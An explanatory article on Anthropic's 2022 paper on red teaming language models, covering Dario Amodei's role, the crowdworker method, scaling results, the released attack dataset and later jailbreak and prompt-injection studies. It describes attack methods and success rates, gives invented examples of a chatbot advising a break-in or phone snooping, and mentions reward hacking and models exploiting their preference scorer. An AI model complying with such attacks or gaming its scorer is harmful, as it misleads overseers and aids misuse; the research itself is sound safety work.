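# Dario Amodei and Anthropic's 2022 paper "Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms"

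## What red teaming is, and what Amodei contributed to the paper

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* is a research paper on how to find, measure and reduce the harmful things that AI language models write. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published it on 22 August 2022. For the study, 324 paid workers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from the company's models in conversation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is one of the paper's 36 authors.

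Amodei's name draws attention to the paper because he later told lawmakers that AI models should be tested, beginning with his testimony to the US Senate in July 2023. The record of who did what on the paper gives little support to reading it as a statement of his own position, although his earlier research supplied an important part of the method.

### The basic terms

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave badly, so that its developers can measure the failures and reduce them. The practice comes from computer security, where companies have people attack their own systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. With a chatbot, the attack is a conversation in which someone might ask for help with a bank robbery or coax the chatbot into insults. The study counts each such recorded conversation as an attack, whether or not it succeeds. In a policy memo on the study,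 Anthropic called red teaming "a dynamic, adaptable, and oftentimes interactive way" to evaluate risk. A person can try a different approach after a refusal, which is impossible with a fixed list of test questions. The study used crowdworkers, who do small tasks for pay through online platforms, and Anthropic did not check whether they had any subject expertise.

A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly estimating which word or word fragment is likely to come next and adding one. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, which training tunes on huge amounts of text. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Anthropic tested models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters to learn their scaling behavior, meaning how a property such as resistance to attack changes as models get larger.

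A model of this kind continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. It starts to act like an assistant once its input contains a sample conversation between a person and an assistant. The study's plain language model received one such sample, while its prompted model received 14, all showing helpful, honest and harmless behavior.

Two further methods depend on human choices between answers. In an invented example, a crowdworker asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbor's house while the neighbor is away. The chatbot gives two answers. In answer A it declines and suggests calling the neighbor, and in answer B it recommends trying the back windows first. In red-teaming mode the worker is told to pick the more harmful answer, so the worker picks B, and the conversation continues from there. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gathered tens of thousands of choices this way in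 *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

A preference model is a model that learns from such choices to score new answers. It takes in a conversation and returns a single number. In the red-teaming study this number is the harmlessness score, and a lower score means a more harmful answer. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted probability that a person would judge A the less harmful is

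P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point gap gives about 73%, and a two-point gap gives about 88%. Only the gaps are meaningful, so a score of zero does not mark a border between harmful and harmless.

The preference model can then filter the chatbot's answers. In rejection sampling, the chatbot writes 16 answers and the user sees only those that the preference model scores as least harmful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, changes the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the preference model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

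All of this depends on the crowdworkers' judgment, which is fairly unreliable. Bai and colleagues agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They also came to doubt the rule of picking the worse answer. It lets an attacker pursue a failure as far as it goes, which suits research on harm, but it yields few examples of a chatbot handling a bad request well. They advised anyone collecting data mainly for training to have workers pick the better answer instead.

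### The work that the study built on

Researchers had paid people to provoke chatbots before Anthropic did. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers chat naturally with a bot while trying to goad it into unsafe replies. Each conversation ran to 14 turns. After every reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and guessed how much of the population would object. Three other people then checked the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, from Facebook's AI laboratory, holds 5,784 conversations. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and only a third of those came from the bots. The chatbots had at most 2.7 billion parameters, the size of the smallest model in Anthropic's study, and none had gone through RLHF.

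Human attackers are slow and expensive, so early in 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to do without them. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write test questions for a chatbot and used a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to flag offensive replies. The question-writing model and the chatbot were both built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The search turned up tens of thousands of offensive replies, along with leaked private training data and real-looking phone numbers that the chatbot gave out as its own. Such a search can only find what its classifier recognizes, and Perez and colleagues had trained theirs on the Facebook conversations, so the automated method still depended indirectly on human attackers. They presented it as one component among many. Anthropic relied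 on people throughout its study and left the comparison with automated attacks for later. Ethan Perez, who led the DeepMind work, also co-wrote the Anthropic paper.

The most direct forerunner was another Anthropic paper, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, February 2022), which Amodei also co-authored. It argued that developers can foresee roughly how much better a larger model will be in general, but not which inputs it will receive or how it will respond to them. It therefore recommended that developers look for harms before release by investing in internal red teaming, and that they publish the techniques, the datasets and the policy choices behind them. Anthropic followed this advice six months later.

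The models came out of two projects to build a general assistant. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described a family of language models with up to 52 billion parameters and the prompt of 14 conversations, about 4,600 words long. Two of the authors wrote the prompt ad hoc. It contains no example of an assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, which matters when judging how well it protects a model against people trying to break it. The plan was to build an aligned assistant first, meaning one that is helpful, honest and harmless, and then to study how its behavior scales and test it against adversaries.

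In April 2022 Bai and colleagues added preference models and RLHF. They already had about 44,000 red-team comparisons, roughly four per conversation, and promised a separate publication on red teaming. Their results made that publication desirable, because models trained only to be helpful were far easier to red team than models also trained to be harmless. The team also conceded that it had measured average behavior and had not tackled the worst case, which a determined attacker looks for.

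### Amodei's earlier safety research

Amodei started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014. In a recent essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his work on the risks of AI to 2016 and links to a paper from that year. There Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five ways in which a machine-learning system can cause accidents, using an office-cleaning robot as the example. The robot might:

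- knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (side effects);
- cover up a mess to collect its reward without cleaning (reward hacking);
- throw out somebody's phone because it cannot ask about every object (the problem of scalable oversight);
- try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration);
- carry its office habits onto a factory floor (distributional shift).

Amodei and Chris Olah, then both at Google Brain, are joint first authors. They chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines, which they thought often led to imprecise speculation.

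"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," which Amodei co-wrote in 2016, is only loosely connected with red teaming. It covers accidents, meaning harm that nobody intends, and leaves security to other researchers, whereas a red-team attacker wants the system to fail. Two of its five problems still apply to red teaming. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when it is impractical to consult human judgment every time, and a preference model is one way to address it. Distributional shift concerns inputs unlike those in training, and attackers supply many such inputs.

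The red teaming paper draws far more directly on Amodei's work of the following year, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Amodei, by then at OpenAI, is the last of its six authors. The team wanted to train software agents for tasks where people can recognize good behavior but cannot write a rule for scoring it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed a person two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A reward model learned to predict these choices, using the same formula as above with the scores summed over each clip, and the agent then trained to maximize the predicted reward. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its surroundings, and about an hour of their time was enough for the backflip. Anthropic's harmlessness scores rely on the same comparison method,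 except that people compare two chatbot answers and choose the worse one, and the label is then reversed.

This preference for problems that researchers can test now became something like company doctrine. Askell and colleagues wrote that when researchers can address a problem directly, "one needs a good excuse for not doing so", and that with capable language models they no longer had one. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) went further, arguing that safety research requires experiments on the largest models, because some methods work only on those and because the company has to learn how safety properties change with scale. It classes red teaming as "alignment science", the work of checking whether safety training has succeeded.

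Some evidence supports the doctrine. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests but raised those of their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on many of the same tests, so experiments on small models alone would have misled them. The red-teaming study gave another example, because RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. But the same argument gives a company a reason to build the systems it worries about. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off and said that safety-motivated research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology. A red-teaming experiment cannot show whether the company has managed this trade-off well.

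### The author list and the contributions appendix

The red-teaming paper ends with an appendix on who did what. Deep Ganguli and Liane Lovitt led the project together, analyzed the data and drafted the text. They designed and ran the experiments with Jackson Kernion, Amanda Askell, Ben Mann and Jack Clark. Saurav Kadavath and Yuntao Bai trained the RLHF models. Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman helped substantially with the framing and presentation.

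Amodei's name appears once, in the closing paragraph on "other contributions". According to that paragraph, the paper's ideas developed in conversations with many of Anthropic's staff, "especially" nine people, including him. He is neither a core contributor nor a corresponding author.

His part in the assistant projects was sometimes larger. In December 2021 he, Olah and Clark gave "expertise and advice". In April 2022, according to Bai and colleagues, he advised the project and led efforts to build and test the infrastructure for reinforcement learning. That is probably his most tangible contribution to the August study, since its RLHF models came from the same line of work. However, the August appendix credits Kamal Ndousse and Andy Jones with building that infrastructure.

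Co-authorship of this kind is good evidence that Amodei knew the work, discussed its ideas and was willing to put his name to it, but weak evidence of anything more specific. The appendix doesn't show which ideas he brought to those discussions. Lovitt, Clark and Ganguli produced the policy proposals, which call for shared norms on how to red team and how to publish the findings. They also set out the arguments for and against releasing the data. As chief executive, Amodei presumably had a say in whether the company would fund and publish the study, but the appendix doesn't cover that.

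Statements under Amodei's own name are a much better guide to his opinions. In the 2026 essay, for instance, he writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developers' safeguards "and how they test them".

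## The experiment of 2021–2022 and what it found about model size

### The workers' task

Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers based in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, another platform for paid online work. It asked them to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and make it "behave badly". It told them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. They wrote a short description of their plan before they began. Anthropic let each worker decide what counted as "harmful".

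Most attacks lasted one to four turns. Because the assistant gave two answers at every turn, the attacker had two chances each time to get a harmful one. An ordinary user sees only one answer, so the study probably overstates how often the same conversation would produce harmful answers in normal use.

After each conversation, the workers rated their own success from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). By these ratings, they succeeded about 35% of the time. Most ratings were near either end of the scale, with more zeros than fours. The workers did five conversations in a row, and those on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for all five. Anthropic assigned the models at random and did not tell the workers which one they were talking to.

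### Twelve models

The assistant ran on one of twelve models, one for each combination of the three sizes (2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, or 2.7B, 13B and 52B) and four types. The plain language model was the control. For the prompted model, Anthropic used further training to build in the effect of the 14 sample conversations, so that they no longer took up space in the input.

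The other two types, rejection sampling and RLHF, add a preference model to the prompted model. In rejection sampling, the preference model scored the 16 answers and the worker chose between the top two. RLHF takes a lot of computation during training and little afterwards, while rejection sampling is the other way round. In both cases the preference model was the same size as the chatbot, so a "52B" rejection sampling system has 104 billion parameters in total.

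The number of attacks on each model varied a great deal:

| Model type | 2.7B | 13B | 52B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted model | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The 52B prompted model drew 46% of all attacks because Anthropic trained its preference models on the workers' choices in those conversations.

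### From a conversation to a harmlessness score

Anthropic's second measure comes from the preference model, which scores each of the assistant's replies based on the whole conversation up to that point. In an invented example, a worker asks how to read a partner's private messages. The assistant declines and suggests an honest talk, which scores 1.5. The worker then says they are worried about the partner's safety, and the assistant gives a vaguer reply that scores 0.4. On the third try, the assistant recommends taking the phone while the partner sleeps, which scores −2.1.

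The attack's minimum harmlessness score is −2.1, the lowest of its three scores. The mean would be about −0.07, which would hide the failure. Anthropic reported the minimum, although using the mean gave much the same results.

The preference model learned only from pairs of answers to the same message, so its training did not determine how harmlessness scores from different conversations compare. Adding five points to every score in one conversation but not another would not change the predicted choices in either. This makes the study's averages less reliable, since they combine scores from thousands of conversations. The scores do carry some information, because attacks with higher self-ratings tended to have lower harmlessness scores. But the scores varied widely at every level of self-rating, which is why Anthropic reported both measures.

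### Results on the two measures

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by harmlessness score, while the other three types stayed flat. Self-ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type, which surprised Anthropic because its earlier work had typically found that larger models produce more toxic text.

Rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack on both measures, though at 52B the RLHF model matched their harmlessness score. Anthropic attributed this to rejection sampling's tendency to pick evasive answers. An assistant that dodges every awkward question is harmless but not very useful, and neither measure recorded usefulness. Both methods improved the average scores, but many individual conversations with these models still ended badly.

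The prompted model did no better than the plain one. Workers rated their success against the two about equally, and at 52B the plain model's responses were scored as less harmful. Anthropic had previously found that prompting with the same 14 conversations reduced toxicity, especially in its largest models, but it had tested this on a fixed set of opening texts called RealToxicityPrompts. It suggested that such texts are less adversarial than a person in conversation. *Safetywashing* (2024), a later analysis of safety benchmarks, found a similar difference. Results on static robustness tests correlate closely with a model's general capability, while results on dynamic tests correlate with it much less. A model can therefore score as safer on a fixed list of inputs without being much harder for a person to attack successfully.

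### How far to trust the RLHF trend

The trend appears only on the score that Anthropic trained the RLHF models to raise. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that it therefore expected these models to score well. A higher score may mean safer answers, or it may mean answers that exploit the preference model's mistakes. The self-ratings, the study's only separate check, do not confirm the trend.

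Training toward the score explains why RLHF models do well on it, but not why the larger ones do better. One possible reason is that each RLHF model was trained with a preference model of its own size, so the preference model also grew from 2.7B to 52B. Rejection sampling counts against this explanation, because its preference models grew too and its scores stayed flat. Larger scoring models are also not always more robust to attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares scoring models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack worked better on larger models.

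Relying on a single automatic score is risky. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automatic evaluators to the same answers from two models. One evaluator gave attack success rates of 4.4% for the first model and 1.9% for the second. Another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, reversing the order. A human annotator found 4.2% and 5.0%, too close to rank the models. Anthropic's study carried an added risk because its preference model had learned from attacks on one prompted model but scored answers from RLHF models, which write differently.

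About 50 workers also made roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging about 620 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. Some workers reused a template to finish their tasks faster. The data therefore mostly reflect what these 50 people tried and are a much weaker guide to attackers in general.

Agreement on what counted as a success was low too. Anthropic had three reviewers rate 500 attacks on the 52B prompted model and 500 on the 52B RLHF model, and compared their ratings with the attackers' own. It used Fleiss's kappa, which measures how far a group of raters agrees beyond what chance would produce:

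kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. If raters call 35% of attacks successful, two of them would agree by chance about 55% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that they actually agreed about 77% of the time.

Anthropic measured agreement between raters with Fleiss's kappa and got 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 after reducing the scale to yes or no, with 3 and 4 counting as yes. Part of the gap arises because Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 and a 4. Excluding the attackers' own ratings raised the yes-or-no figure to 0.55. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter, 2024), which reanalyzes Anthropic's attacks, cites a common guideline that calls values above 0.6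 substantial and those below 0.2 poor or slight. Anthropic called the agreement "poor to fair".

The flat self-ratings are more than noise, because random disagreement largely averages out over more than 2,200 attacks on each RLHF model. A habit shared by the workers could still skew the ratings. For instance, if workers judged their success against what they had come to expect from the assistant, their ratings could stay level while its answers improved.

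Anthropic's reply to such doubts is a mixed-effects analysis, a regression that gives each worker a separate baseline. In outline:

result = worker's baseline + attack intent + platform + model size + model type + (size × type)

The baseline accounts for some workers being better attackers than others. Attack intent is the harmlessness score of the plan the worker wrote beforehand, and platform is either Mechanical Turk or Upwork. The last term allows size to matter for one model type and not another. Anthropic ran the analysis for both measures and concluded that its main results held, but it did not publish the coefficients.

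This analysis deals reasonably well with the worry that stronger attackers happened to get the smaller RLHF models. It does not fix the circular scoring, because the harmlessness score is still the outcome it tries to explain. It also uses that score to measure workers' intent, although the preference model had learned from assistants' answers and not from workers' plans. Each worker has one baseline for all twelve models, so the analysis would not account for a worker who was good at breaking small RLHF models and bad at breaking large ones.

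### Later studies of size and robustness

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, described Anthropic's result as a weak correlation and pointed out that a clear trend is hard to identify from three model sizes. They tested a much wider range of sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in the Pythia family and from 0.5 to 14 billion in Qwen2.5. Most of their tests used classifiers, such as a spam filter. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so nobody has to judge how harmful a response is.

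Without safety training, size helped on some tasks and not on others. In classifying film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In detecting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. But when Howe and colleagues put harmful questions to safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models, resistance rose steadily with size. They also found that larger classifiers needed fewer examples of attacks in training to reach a given level of robustness.

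This result is the best support for Anthropic's finding because it shows the same pattern, in which size helps after safety training but does not reliably help without it. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the chat models' answers, so the result does not depend on a score that the experimenters had trained the models to raise.

The benefit of size also depends on the attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tested Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed half the time. The largest model took 20 times as much as the smallest for a computation-heavy attack that requires access to the model's parameters, and 2.8 times as much for a lighter attack that uses ready-made templates. Most of the factor of 20 comes from the computation needed to run the larger model, which is about 14 times as much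 because it has 14 times as many parameters. Success rates within ten attempts are more informative. They fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest for the computation-heavy attack, but only from 99% to 94% for the template attack. Anthropic's workers could only type messages, so their attacks were closer to the template attack.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared four training stages of a single 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3. The low-effort attack succeeded every time against the base model, 50% of the time after the first stage of further training, 67% after the second and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Training changed the success rate far more than size had in the Qwen2.5 comparison. Further training both lowered and raised the rate, so reinforcement learning does not protect a model unless it rewards the right behavior.

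Two comparisons of openly available models from late 2026 give size a modest role at most:

- *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers seven models. The larger ones tended to be more robust (a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success), but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 18% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.
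- *JailBound* (2026) includes three model families in which a mid-sized model was more vulnerable than both its smaller and its larger relatives.

Large public competitions are closer to Anthropic's design because people make the attacks. The targets are mostly commercial models whose developers do not publish parameter counts, so the organizers usually compare robustness with general capability instead of size. The competitions also test agents, which can use tools such as email, and many of the attacks hide instructions in material the agent reads.

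In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou and colleagues report on a competition in which almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 62,000 times. They found little consistent relation between a model's robustness and its size or capability. GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o but was not proportionally more robust. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped judge the entries, used attacks from the same competition in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It found that capability was associated with about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defenses. When AISI tested two systems released six months apart, expert attackers needed 10 minutes to break one and more than 7 hours to break the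 other.

A second competition had a similar overall outcome. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and their correlation with capability was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, however, attacks succeeded less often against more capable models, as one would expect from the 2022 paper: 0.5% for Opus, the most capable, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. This is a fairer comparison than one across companies because models from one developer probably share much of their safety training. But it covers only three models, and, as in 2022, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

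Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, argue that attack success depends on the gap in capability between attacker and target. They had language models attack 29 target models in more than 600 pairings and measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Attacks worked well when the attacker was at least as capable as the target, but success dropped quickly once the target was more capable. The fitted curve explains 83% of the variation among targets, but only after the team excluded four early Llama models that were much more robust than their test scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute that robustness to unusually heavy safety training, which again suggests that training can outweigh capability.

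Their curve may explain the flat lines in Anthropic's study. If the workers were far more capable than all of the models, which seems likely for 2022, a somewhat larger model would not have been much harder for them to attack. Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human red teaming will become less effective as models overtake people. They acknowledge that this forecast treats a human attacker as a fixed score on a knowledge test, whereas people learn from each success and reuse what worked.

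More capable models do not always follow such a curve either. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports automated attacks on three recent Anthropic models. The success rate for the two kinds of attack used on all three was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5, and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest model.

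## The released dataset and Anthropic's later red teaming, 2022–2026

### What Anthropic released

Anthropic published all 38,961 attacks on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data. The workers had produced them between November 2021 and June 2022. Each record has up to ten fields. The attack in the right-hand column is invented, as is the earlier one about a partner's phone.

| Field | What it holds | Invented example |
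|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The whole conversation | Three requests and three replies |
| Minimum harmlessness score | The lowest score of any reply | −2.1 |
| Rating | The worker's own rating, 0 to 4 | 3 |
| Model size | Number of parameters | 52 billion |
| Model type | One of the four types | Prompted |
| Task description | The worker's plan | "Get help spying on my partner" |
| Task description score | The plan's harmlessness score | 0.8 |
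| Worker number | An arbitrary identifier | 142 |
| Upwork | Whether the worker came from Upwork | No |
| Tags | Topics that reviewers chose later | Non-violent unethical behavior |

Anthropic did not release the preference model, so outsiders can read its scores but cannot score new text with it. Harandizadeh and colleagues trained a regression model on the published scores to imitate the preference model.

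Few records have tags. For each of the 1,000 attacks they re-rated, the three reviewers each chose up to two of 20 topics as tags. The datasheet, a standard form describing a dataset's contents and origin, therefore lists 1,000 tagged records, but Harandizadeh and colleagues found only 742, about 2% of the total.

The five most common topics were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behavior such as lying or cheating, and bullying and harassment. Attacks involving non-violent unethical behavior had the highest success rate of the five, perhaps because they are subtler. Anthropic also plotted every transcript on a map that places similar conversations close together. Requests for advice on violence succeeded more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. In its policy memo, Anthropic said that workers rated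 misinformation attacks as more successful than digital piracy attacks, and suggested that developers use such differences to decide what to monitor.

Harandizadeh and colleagues used software to sort the transcripts and found three categories that matched the human tags well. By their counts, about 28% of 12,397 attacks seeking help with malicious acts succeeded, compared with 21% of 9,907 seeking discriminatory or hateful content and 18% of 1,713 seeking private or dangerous information. The mix of models differs between categories, so these percentages are only a rough guide to which attacks the models resisted best. Among successful attacks, the preference model scored answers in the information category as less harmful than those in the other two, though the sample was small.

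In one cluster of 916 attacks, red teamers tried to extract personal information. Anthropic searched the data for patterns such as addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers, checked a sample by hand and removed every match before release. The model had made up some of the addresses, and others were hard to verify. According to the datasheet, some personal information may remain.

### The decision to publish

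Anthropic's main argument for releasing the dataset was that few others could afford to collect such data. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and Anthropic estimated that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Other researchers could use the attacks to build safety classifiers or to study automated red teaming. Anthropic also wanted to strengthen the norm of sharing red teaming results, since most organizations have reasons to keep embarrassing failures private.

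Anthropic's main worry about releasing the dataset was that somebody could use the conversations to train a harmful model. In June 2022 an independent researcher had done something similar, training a model called GPT-4chan on posts from an offensive message board. The data might also reveal weaknesses in deployed systems or distress readers. Anthropic also listed bad press as a drawback, because people could pick out the nastiest examples.

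Academic experts and representatives of three companies that deploy language models generally favored release. Anthropic still said it had made the decision "in a vacuum" and wished for a neutral forum to discuss such questions. The published uses of the data are largely defensive, which supports the decision, although anyone who trained a harmful model on it would have little reason to publish the work.

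Anthropic warned workers about the content, let them choose topics they could tolerate and encouraged them to take breaks. The reviewers, who had to read other people's attacks, could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a chat channel with the researchers. The reviewers reported little distress (an average of 0.31 out of 4 for "upset"), but that figure comes from 49 survey responses by 15 people.

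### How others have used the data

The same GitHub repository also holds the pairs of answers that Bai and colleagues collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Researchers often call both datasets HH-RLHF, so it is hard to tell from a brief mention which one they used.

Llama Guard, a Meta filter that labels a user's message or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe, was an early and influential use of the dataset. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, kept only the first human message of each conversation in Anthropic's data, had one of Meta's models write new replies, and asked Meta's expert red team to label both. This produced 13,997 labeled pairs, three quarters of which were used for training.

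Meta's experts judged 7,228, or 52%, of the opening messages they labeled from Anthropic's crowdworkers to be safe. Some attacks presumably began innocently and turned harmful later, and a filter trained on first messages would not learn to recognize that pattern. Of the messages not judged safe, 3,915 concerned criminal planning. The crowdworkers, who chose their own topics, wrote little about some of the gravest risks, with only 166 messages concerning illegal weapons and 89 concerning suicide or self-harm.

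*IterAlign* (2024), a method for aligning language models through written principles, used the full set of transcripts in its experiments. *OneShield* (2025), which describes a system of filters for language models, listed the red-team data among its datasets and benchmarks. According to *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026), AEGIS-2.0, a set of about 34,000 conversations for training safety filters, draws some of its prompts from HH-RLHF.

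The data probably makes up a shrinking share of the training data for newer filters. According to a comparison in *TRACE* (2026), Google's ShieldGemma and the first three generations of Llama Guard were trained partly on HH-RLHF, while Llama Guard 4 (2025) used only Meta's own data. Training sets have also grown, from 10,500 examples for ShieldGemma to 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard (2025) and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard (2026).

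### What audits found

The most thorough audit covers the companion pairs, not the 38,961 transcripts. It still bears on the red-teaming method because the "harmless" pairs came from workers who were trying to provoke harm without a definition of it. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 answers marked as the less harmful of two. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant failed to give a useful answer, for example by repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the worker had marked them as better only because the alternative was worse.

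The team then trained three small, older models on the data. One of them, GPT-2 large, went from refusing almost nothing to refusing 61% of unsafe requests, but it also refused 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe questions that mentioned African Americans, compared with 30% of those that mentioned young people. When Chehbouni and colleagues removed every conversation whose prompt named an identity group, refusals of safe requests fell to 23%, and refusals of unsafe ones fell to 49%.

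In the data's defense, a preference model can learn something useful from two bad answers, because a comparison only has to show which is worse. Problems arise when developers treat the preferred answer as a good one, as Chehbouni and colleagues did when they first trained their models to imitate the preferred answers. Their training method is common, so the problem is likely to affect other users of the data. Their reading of the conversations was also limited, because the team did the labeling itself and only one person read each conversation.

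Later studies have tried to estimate how many of the labels are wrong:

- *RLTHF* (2025) trained a preference model on the human choices and reversed the 25% of labels with which that model disagreed. Training on the corrected labels gave better results overall.
- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) kept only pairs in which an automatic judge found the preferred answer safe and the other unsafe. Just 3,969 of 49,388 pairs, or 8%, passed, mostly because the rejected answer was safe too.
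- *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 suspicious pairs among 8,552 reserved for testing. One AI judge confirmed 191 errors. At least two of three judges agreed on 118, and all three on only 38.

The studies define errors differently, so their figures cannot be combined into a single error rate. The judge in the 2026 curriculum study rated 6.6% of preferred answers unsafe, while Chehbouni and colleagues found 43.7% harmful, though the two studies may have looked at different parts of the data. The disagreement among the AI judges resembles the low agreement among Anthropic's reviewers in 2022. Cleaning the labels helps with plain mistakes, but it cannot provide the definition of harm missing from the original instructions.

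### Why Anthropic turned to experts

Anthropic admitted in 2022 that it did not know whether its workers could judge some of the answers they received. A person without training in chemistry or weapons cannot tell whether alarming instructions would work, and so might count a confident but useless answer as a successful attack or overlook a dangerous one. Anthropic suggested asking outside organizations with expertise in particular fields to red team its systems.

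The crowdworkers also missed some kinds of attack. None of them tried to get harmful code from the models, even though the models had been trained partly on computer code. Anthropic could have suggested this in the instructions but kept them open-ended to encourage creativity. Its own staff informally found successful kinds of attack that don't appear in the released data. Asking more crowdworkers to do the same task would probably not have closed these gaps.

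Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes the change of approach. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts testing whether its model could give harmful biological information. The experts first defined which information would be dangerous, in what combination, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be. They then worked with the model through a secure interface that lacked the monitoring on Anthropic's public products. In 2022 a single harmful-sounding answer could count as a success, but these experts looked for chains of accurate information, since real harm usually requires many correct steps.

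The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, infrequently in most of the areas studied but more often in others. Larger models appeared more capable, and Anthropic expected access to tools to increase the risk. It judged that the danger the model added beyond that of the internet alone was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast," and thought that serious risks could arrive within two to three years. Changes in training reduced harmful answers, as did filters on the model's output, and Anthropic used both in its public model.

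Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic published no success rates, questions or comparison group. Some secrecy is reasonable for this subject, but the claim that a model helps more than the internet needs a comparison, and Anthropic listed a test against a search engine as future work. The study provides better evidence that experts can find risks crowdworkers miss than of how large those risks are. Amodei cited the work in Senate testimony the day before Anthropic published it.

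### Tests of safeguards and of real help

By 2025 Anthropic had developed answer filtering into a separate defense, which it tested in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The classifiers check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and they learn from artificial examples based on written rules about permitted content. Anthropic invited people to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the safeguards on most forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours, none of the 183 active participants found one that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

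That prototype also blocked too many harmless requests. An improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and using 23.7% more computation. Measuring refusals corrected a weakness of the 2022 study, which had not recorded how useful the models were.

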